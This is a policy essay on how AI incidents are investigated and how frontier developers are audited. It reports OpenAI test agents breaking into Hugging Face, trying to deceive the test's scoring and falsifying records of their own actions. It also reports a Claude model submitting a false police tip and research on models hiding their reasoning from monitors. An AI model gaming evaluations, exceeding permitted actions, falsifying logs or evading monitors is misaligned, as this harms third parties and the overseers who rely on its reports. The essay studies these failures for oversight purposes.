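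Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more worrying because better monitoring would not have fixed it. Two weeks before the break-in, the June alert reached people who could have stopped the test, but they let it continue. No one outside the company could overrule them or knew there was a decision to make.

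### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood carried it out, and they described their terms of access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

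The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. The investigators reported that they could not draw confident conclusions from these and proposed a fuller set. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing transcripts because collecting the fuller set would take too long. On the second visit, the investigators worked out that most of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. OpenAI checked and estimated that they had seen roughly 30 per cent of it. It then invited them back for two more days and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

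The investigators found the gap by picking 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looking for each sender among the transcripts. In the final set of transcripts they could identify 99 of the senders, and they estimated that the set covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity. Auditors could use the same method to test whether any developer has handed over everything relevant.

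The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. A report written after the planned two days would have left that out. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it was not obliged to.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the agents had come to behave this way during training. OpenAI added one of the questions, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It probably had, because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks may be impossible, and agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to look for ways to cheat.

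Before publication, OpenAI could remove anything not already public, except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

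### Where the two accounts differ

The companies' critics had to piece the story together from two reports published on the same day, which covered different ground.

| | OpenAI's report | The METR and Redwood report |
|---|---|---|
| Main period covered | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
| Earlier warnings and OpenAI's response | Described | Outside the agreed scope |
| What the agents were after | Solutions to the test | Mainly information about how the test was scored |
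| Falsified records | No effect on the logs that graders or monitors ultimately see | Found in about 7 per cent of transcripts |
| Control over the text | OpenAI | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's removals |

OpenAI had already revealed in a conference talk on 5 August that the agents had been communicating. The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

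The two reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI described agents looking for answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. They had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scoring and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' work, though they had no time to check the sorting carefully. If they are right, the agents were trying to corrupt the evaluation as well as pass it, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on evaluations.

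The disagreement about falsified records is harder to resolve. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, all of which looked like small, obvious experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two accounts may describe different logs or tests. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

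OpenAI's own report revealed the most embarrassing facts about the company's conduct, which were the May sighting and the decision in June to let the test run. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess either one and examined only the agents' behaviour. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but retained it to assist the company's lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep a consultant's work confidential.

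### What the outside investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues could not run new tests on the research model that had driven the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from finding out what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances.

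The investigators also could not read most of the evidence themselves, because many transcripts would have filled thousands of pages. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents they were investigating. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators never caught it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

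The records were not fully secure. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could have altered the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that anything important had changed. OpenAI's own model did much of the analysis, so the investigation came close to the case that *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades at zero for independence. It was still far better than OpenAI's account alone, because it produced findings that OpenAI had not published.

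One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI could remove text and withhold future access. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. Both points have merit, because the investigators were free to reach their own conclusions but OpenAI decided which questions they could ask and what they could publish.

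### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Anthropic announced that its models had also entered outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

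On 9 October Anthropic published a second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one test it covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia with a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but admitted that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

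The notification went to spam, and the police did not pass the tip on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing its own test logs. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 11 to publish its report. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A headline in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

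Other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. That may well be correct, but the company was assessing harm it had caused to other people.

Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automated check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a member of staff. This kind of check addresses the main weakness in the Philadelphia case, which was slow detection. Anthropic had recorded the tip from the start, but evidently nobody looked at the record for more than two months.

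An external check would probably have missed the tip. Hugging Face's security staff noticed thousands of unusual actions on their servers, but the police had only one message in a spam folder, with nothing to suggest that an AI model had written it. An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's test logs might have found the message, but only by searching a huge volume of records for something nobody had reported.

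### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the break-in secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that others in the industry pressed OpenAI within days of its first statement. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after completing its review. Publishing the report and inviting METR in could also earn the company some credit for openness.

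Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose the false tip. If it had said nothing, the police might never have known. Publishing brought it critical headlines and a public rebuke, and companies that expect the same response have a reason not to search their old logs. The police complained about how long Anthropic took. Delay is the right thing to penalise, because doing so gives companies a reason to search sooner. A legal deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident, like the EU's, could have shortened only the last 11 days of the delay.

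What a company admits in a report can also be used against it in court. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had acknowledged in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which could help a plaintiff prove that the attack was foreseeable. The lawsuit may make OpenAI and its competitors more careful about safety, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to cut such admissions from future reports. Courts can usually compel a company to hand over internal records, so leaving out an admission doesn't fully protect the company, though it does make a case harder to start.

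The outside investigators had incentives of their own. METR refuses payment for this kind of work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. METR could lose access by being too honest, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors could lose a client's fees, and access may be worth more than a fee to a research organisation.

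### The case for guaranteed access

If outsiders had a right to investigate, developers could not reward lenient investigators by inviting them back. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

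Leicht, who writes about AI policy, goes further. He wants the US government to secure access for outside evaluators to investigate incidents, and for a few of them to work permanently inside each leading developer, reading logs, talking to executives and following staff discussions. He argues that testing finished models is not enough because some of the most dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before release. The June decision at OpenAI fits his argument, because an embedded evaluator might have heard about the alert and asked why the test was still running.

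Leicht prefers private evaluators to government officials because they have expertise the government lacks, already have working relationships with safety staff, and can serve whichever agency ends up in charge of AI. He also thinks placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. The evaluators would have no power to give orders. They would report what they saw to the government, which would decide what to do.

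Leicht's evaluators, like the embedded ones the EU's AI Office is considering, might grow too close to the company they examine. Leicht replies that this is a bigger problem while developers can choose whether to be examined, and that evaluators with official backing could be more confrontational. He would also rotate them between companies, but he admits the problem remains unsolved. His reply is convincing where evaluators might go easy on a company to keep their access, but less convincing where they become friends with its staff, because a mandate would not prevent that.

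Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time, so he would start with requests from the White House, which developers have so far been reluctant to refuse. Requests would be quick but would not guarantee access. Access would depend on the administration's goodwill instead of the company's, and an administration that favoured a developer could choose not to ask. Leicht concedes that he would prefer a law.

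The risk of leaks is a serious objection to any such scheme, but the August investigation suggests that developers can manage much of that risk. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, requested data instead of searching its systems, and let OpenAI remove secrets before publication. The last precaution is the easiest to abuse. A law could keep it but have someone other than the company settle disputes about what counts as a secret.

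Evaluators can cause incidents too, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did when agents in its tests acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they run, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Outside evaluators who are given a right of access should therefore have to meet security requirements.

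The investigation did not delay the most urgent work, although developers may also object that investigations slow down the people dealing with an emergency. OpenAI had stopped the tests, warned Hugging Face and shut down the research model before the investigators arrived. Their visits did take up the time of about nine researchers, and OpenAI took until the middle of August to assemble the data. The investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, which is fast for an accident investigation, though two of the industry's leading developers can release new models in less time.

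### Models that are harder to monitor

Both companies responded to their incidents with more monitoring, and OpenAI's plan depends heavily on automated systems that read its models' written reasoning. These systems are meant to alert staff within about half an hour of finding something alarming, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating, but OpenAI made it with hindsight.

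Future models may be harder to monitor. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and in simulations they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

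These tests measured what models can do when instructed, so they do not show how often models hide anything in ordinary use. The monitor still caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions, and models struggled to keep information out of very long reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

The trend affects both internal and external checkers, because they depend on the same records, but it is likely to hurt outsiders more. If a model's written reasoning stops being informative, its developer can question the model again, rerun the test with small changes or examine the model's internal activity. Wijk and colleagues could do none of these with the research model, and almost everything they concluded about the agents' aims came from what the agents had written. Six days with the same kind of transcripts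 would reveal much less about a model whose reasoning mostly did not appear in them. Outside investigators would therefore learn less each year under a law that guaranteed them the logs but not the right to test the model.

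## Illinois and the White House accord: outside auditors hired by the developer

Outsiders could examine OpenAI's records of the July break-in because OpenAI invited them. An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In September six companies made the White House a similar promise, which no law enforces. Under both arrangements, the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

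### Which developers need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It requires audits only for "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the audit by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But a start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model and has little revenue needs no audit, however dangerous its model is.

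The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover biased hiring software or a false tip to the police.

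From January 2027 each large developer must also file a disclosure statement every year with the state's emergency management agency, or pay $1,000 for each day it is late. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which ones owe an audit. They could not do this under New York City's hiring law. The companies share the cost of running the scheme, so the agency should have less reason than New York City's department to say it lacks resources.

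### What the auditor has to decide

From 2028 a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the Act's term for a safety policy, and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The Act sets no limits of its own on any of these.

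The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, including its own framework, and must explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". If Dunmore promised to run its biology test before every release but skipped it before one release in ten, a strict auditor would report a material deviation, while a lenient one could conclude that Dunmore had substantially complied.

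The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior people in charge enough power. This assessment may be the more useful half of the audit, because it depends less on what the company promised. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about its agents. An auditor assessing internal controls could ask who had the authority to stop the test and whether that person heard about the alert, even if the framework covered neither point.

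Some of the Act's other duties seem to fall outside the audit. For example, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. That duty is in a different section from the one the auditor checks, so the auditor would look at how Dunmore's framework handles incidents but might not have to check whether Dunmore had reported one to the state.

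The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway. Three of the Act's four definitions require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions during a test meant to measure hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could argue either way about whether those small experiments showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

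### Who may do the audit, and what they can see

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those come mostly from other fields. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a competence rule written in 2026 may be hard to apply in 2028.

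Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Individual members of the audit team may have conflicts of interest as long as the report lists them.

The Act lacks many of the protections for auditors' independence that other systems use. It does not explicitly ban auditors from selling consulting services to the developer, although a court might decide that a large consulting contract is a financial interest. It also does not limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client. In Gujarat, colleges back-checked auditors' work, but nobody does so under the Act, and its penalties apply only to developers.

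The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly mention staff interviews or model tests. An auditor could insist that both are necessary, but the developer could hire one who would not insist. An audit at AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, in which the auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of what it does in practice, would probably satisfy the Act.

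### Who reads the report

Only the developer receives the full report automatically. It must keep an unredacted copy while the model is on the market and for five years afterwards. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version.

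The developer redacts the audit report and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. OpenAI could also remove text from the METR and Redwood report, but the investigators said they had marked the important removals. An Illinois auditor has no duty to mark removals, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent it. The attorney general could probably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and that reason might be in the redacted passages. Letting officials read the full report in confidence would fix this with little downside, since the Act already exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests.

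The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no date by which the auditor must deliver it. A developer that disliked a draft could end the contract and hire another auditor. The Act doesn't require developers to disclose such a change, though US listed companies must disclose a change of financial auditor. A developer with no completed audit for the year would still risk a penalty.

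Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a developer must also send the Illinois agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries give officials some view of models the public never sees, and of the period before release, when a company may use a more capable model than any it sells and the EU's AI Act may not apply. But they are still an internal check, because the company makes the assessments itself. A developer also has little reason to look hard for a danger that it would then have to describe to the state.

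### What a bad report would cost

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publishing a misleading statement about safety work and breaking the developer's own framework. For the smallest company that needs an audit, with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

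Suppose Dunmore would earn $2 million by skipping the biology test and launching two weeks early. A $1 million penalty for a first violation would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The maximum penalty for a later violation would deter it only if the chance of paying were above two-thirds. Using the earlier invented figures, the expected penalty for a first violation is $180,000 if the outside auditor is independent and $60,000 if the auditor fears losing the client. The Act applies penalties per violation, so several broken promises could add up to more, but the attorney general would have to prove each one.

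The maximum penalty for skipping the first audit is also about what Brundage and colleagues guess an AAL-2 audit would cost. A company could save money legally by buying the lightest audit available, for perhaps a third to a half of that amount.

The penalties are so small that the Act's effect will depend mostly on the other consequences of a bad report. The report is public, so business customers, insurers and investors can read it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a company could lose far more from investors' reaction to a bad report than from penalties sought by the attorney general.

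An adverse finding could also help people who sue after an accident. The Act does not let private citizens sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, and a report showing that a developer knew of a weakness would be useful evidence of negligence. According to Duball, plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in are already invoking California's frontier AI law to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI.

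Dunmore can go ahead with a release despite a bad report. It also does not have to respond to the auditor's recommendations, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to do so. If Dunmore kept breaking its framework, it would risk the $3 million penalty for later violations. If reputation matters a great deal to AI developers, the Illinois audits should change their behaviour. New York City's employers are a discouraging precedent, but they could avoid bad publicity by not publishing, which Illinois developers cannot legally do.

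### How the audit duty survived in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resemble the Illinois law in most other respects. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. As amended in 2026, the New York law appears to rely on these frameworks and reports rather than a yearly audit, though accounts differ because early drafts required one.

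In California and New York, a developer that breaks its framework can therefore be fairly confident outsiders won't find out unless an employee speaks up or something goes badly wrong. In Illinois, by contrast, an outside auditor checks for breaches every year.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note on the Act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country. The Illinois audit could also affect people outside the state. A developer has little reason to write a separate framework for Illinois, so the auditor would in practice be checking the one that Californians and New Yorkers also rely on.

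Legislators in California had twice tried to require audits. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed it, as did OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models. After the bill was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but its sponsor removed the requirement before the bill passed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

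The dispute was partly about cost and the lack of agreed standards, and partly about whether states should regulate frontier AI at all. A developer facing fifty different audit laws would have a legitimate complaint. The Trump administration has made the same argument, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Duball reports that Trump also opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, which would leave only voluntary promises if states were barred from regulating.

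The Illinois legislature still passed its bill, which had sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and that the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later.

The Act includes a provision meant to address the complaint about conflicting rules. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets requirements for incident reports and outside audits that are at least as strict, the state agency must designate it as an alternative that developers can follow instead. Illinois then treats a developer's breach of the federal version as a breach of the Act. The administration could free developers from the Illinois audit by creating a federal audit requirement that is at least as strict.

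### What the companies promised the White House

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text with four layers of checking. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company acts.

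This is close to the "three lines of defense" that large companies already use, with an outsider added. It also fits the events of 2026 better than the Illinois law does, because the controls must address models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, even if fewer than 50 people are hurt. The break-in would have been within the remit of OpenAI's auditor.

The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the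 White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" the board committee meet by 31 January as well to review compliance.

Awkwardly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor could usefully point out weak spots in a draft in January, but it would then be auditing standards it had helped to write. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, because the auditor has no deadline.

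| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Legal, for developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Voluntary, for six companies |
| What the auditor judges | Substantial compliance, and internal controls | Whether the controls are working |
| Standard | The developer's own framework, which must cover ten matters | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
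| Who receives the findings | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Deadline for results | Publication within 30 days of receipt, with no date for finishing | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None |

Whether controls work is a better question than whether a company has complied with its policy. To answer it properly, an auditor would have to try to defeat the controls as well as read about them. But under the accord the auditor's findings go to the board, and a bad finding brings no penalty from outside the company unless someone passes it on.

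Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are complex. Their complexity is a reason to hire skilled outsiders and give them time, and the accord he had just signed requires the companies to bring outsiders in. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reduces the terms to three, the last of which is "police yourselves".

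Supporters of the accord can point out that it takes effect a year before the Illinois audits and names the companies it covers, which avoids disputes over thresholds. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". But it would not meet the Illinois test for a federal substitute, because it creates no binding requirement and has no standard for reporting incidents.

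Anthropic, one of the signatories, has already gone well beyond the accord's terms. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's access comes close to the best arrangement in the deterrence model, but Anthropic can still end it. Another signatory could meet the same commitment by having its auditor conduct a week of interviews and send the board a favourable letter.

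### Who audits the auditors

That range of possible audits worries some auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers would read as approval of the whole system. It might also have helped design the controls it was judging. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and an independent review of assessors' work.

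Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and her proposals would help it compete. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, states this motive openly, arguing that a credible market protects the public and also "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". Their interest is a reason to look closely at the remedy, but it does not make them wrong, since honest auditors in Gujarat also faced cheaper rivals. If accreditation rewarded experience with financial or security audits, it could favour established firms over a non-profit like METR that knows far more about frontier models. Desai accepts that assessments need both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to judge everything.

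Evaluators have proposed stricter terms for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar frontier companies from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the company.

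The last condition is the hardest to meet. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in it and do not depend on it, but Accenture has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is big enough to survive losing that work, so it may not be dependent in the usual sense. It would still seem to fail the forum's test, and an Accenture evaluator with bad news to report would know that colleagues were selling Claude.

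The Illinois Act addresses part of Desai's complaint. It requires auditors to be competent, bars financial interests and fees that depend on the result, and makes auditors describe their methods and conflicts of interest in the report. The accord would be stronger if its signatories adopted those clauses. But neither arrangement assigns anyone to check whether an auditor's findings are true. California legislators have considered a public registry of auditors, and some reformers want the state to approve auditors.

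### Whether the audits reward weak promises

Illinois and the White House both let a company write most of the standard for its own audit. For example, Dunmore might promise to run its biology test before every release and to hold back any model that scores above 60 per cent, while a rival promises to "consider biological risks where appropriate". If both release ten models in a year and Dunmore forgets to test one, its auditor reports a material deviation and the attorney general can seek $1 million. The rival tests none of its models and only holds a short meeting about each, but its auditor finds substantial compliance, so Dunmore gets the worse report even though the public is safer with Dunmore.

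A larger penalty would make this problem worse. If a strict promise carried a 20 per cent chance each year of a lapse that led to the maximum penalty, a $1 million maximum would cost Dunmore an average of $200,000 a year, which a company of its size can ignore. A $15 million maximum would cost it an average of $3 million a year, and its lawyers would have good reason to suggest vaguer wording. If a legislature raised the penalty without setting minimum promises, companies could follow their frameworks more closely but promise less in them.

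Several pressures counter this incentive. The rival has to publish its framework, so journalists and customers can compare it with Dunmore's. It cannot leave out any of the ten matters, and the auditor's assessment of internal controls could reveal that the meetings achieved nothing. If the rival has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has already agreed to define measurable risk levels and would have to explain why it promised Americans less. These pressures depend on people reading long technical documents and caring about the difference.

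Common standards would help more. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. An Illinois auditor could therefore ask about a rule the six companies had agreed on. The companies would be writing the rule for themselves, however, and might agree only to what the least careful of them would accept. Even a weak common standard would be better than "where appropriate", because every auditor could then test every company against the same wording.

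The Act could require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the company followed it. An opinion on adequacy would involve more judgement, and an auditor hoping to keep the client would be tempted to make it favourable. But someone with technical knowledge would at least have to sign a statement that the rival's promise was good enough.

A smaller fix would be to require 30 days' notice before a weaker limit in a developer's framework takes effect. The Act gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish it and the reasons for it. If Dunmore's new chatbot scored 65 per cent, Dunmore could raise its limit to 70, release the chatbot the same day and explain the change nearly a month later, without breaking the new framework. Advance notice would stop a company from loosening its limit to release a particular model.

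## Proposals to change who selects and pays the checker: licences, government testing and insurance

Neither Illinois nor the White House accord uses the random assignment and central payment that were part of Gujarat's reform. Legislators elsewhere in the United States have mostly tried a milder remedy, in which the state decides who may act as a verifier but the developer still picks one. Other proposals would have the government test models itself, or make developers buy insurance so that the checker is an insurer that loses money if it misjudges the risk.

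### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea behind state-approved verifiers "regulatory markets". The government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators. Developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight, and the regulators compete to find better ways of reaching the outcomes. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, explains the case for this approach before criticising it. Legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and a rule written today may be out of date next year. A specialist firm could update its tests without waiting for a new law.

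Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, proposed a voluntary version. Developers that met a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, according to the LessWrong post *Liability for misuse of models*. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

Four recent American measures approve or register verifiers, but only the federal bill would require developers to hire one.

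| Measure | Who approves the verifier | Who selects it | Who pays | What certification is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants one | The developer may | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, through a register | The developer | The developer may | Nothing specified |
| Connecticut's pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | The developer, if it wants one | Not specified | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
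| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Department of Commerce | The developer, which must retain one | The developer, by implication | Compliance with a legal duty |

### California's two laws

SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that some commentary on it no longer describes the law. In an early version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature dropped that presumption. A weaker version won final approval on 30 August 2026, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September together with AB 1405, citing "concerns raised in recent incidents", as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework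 for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

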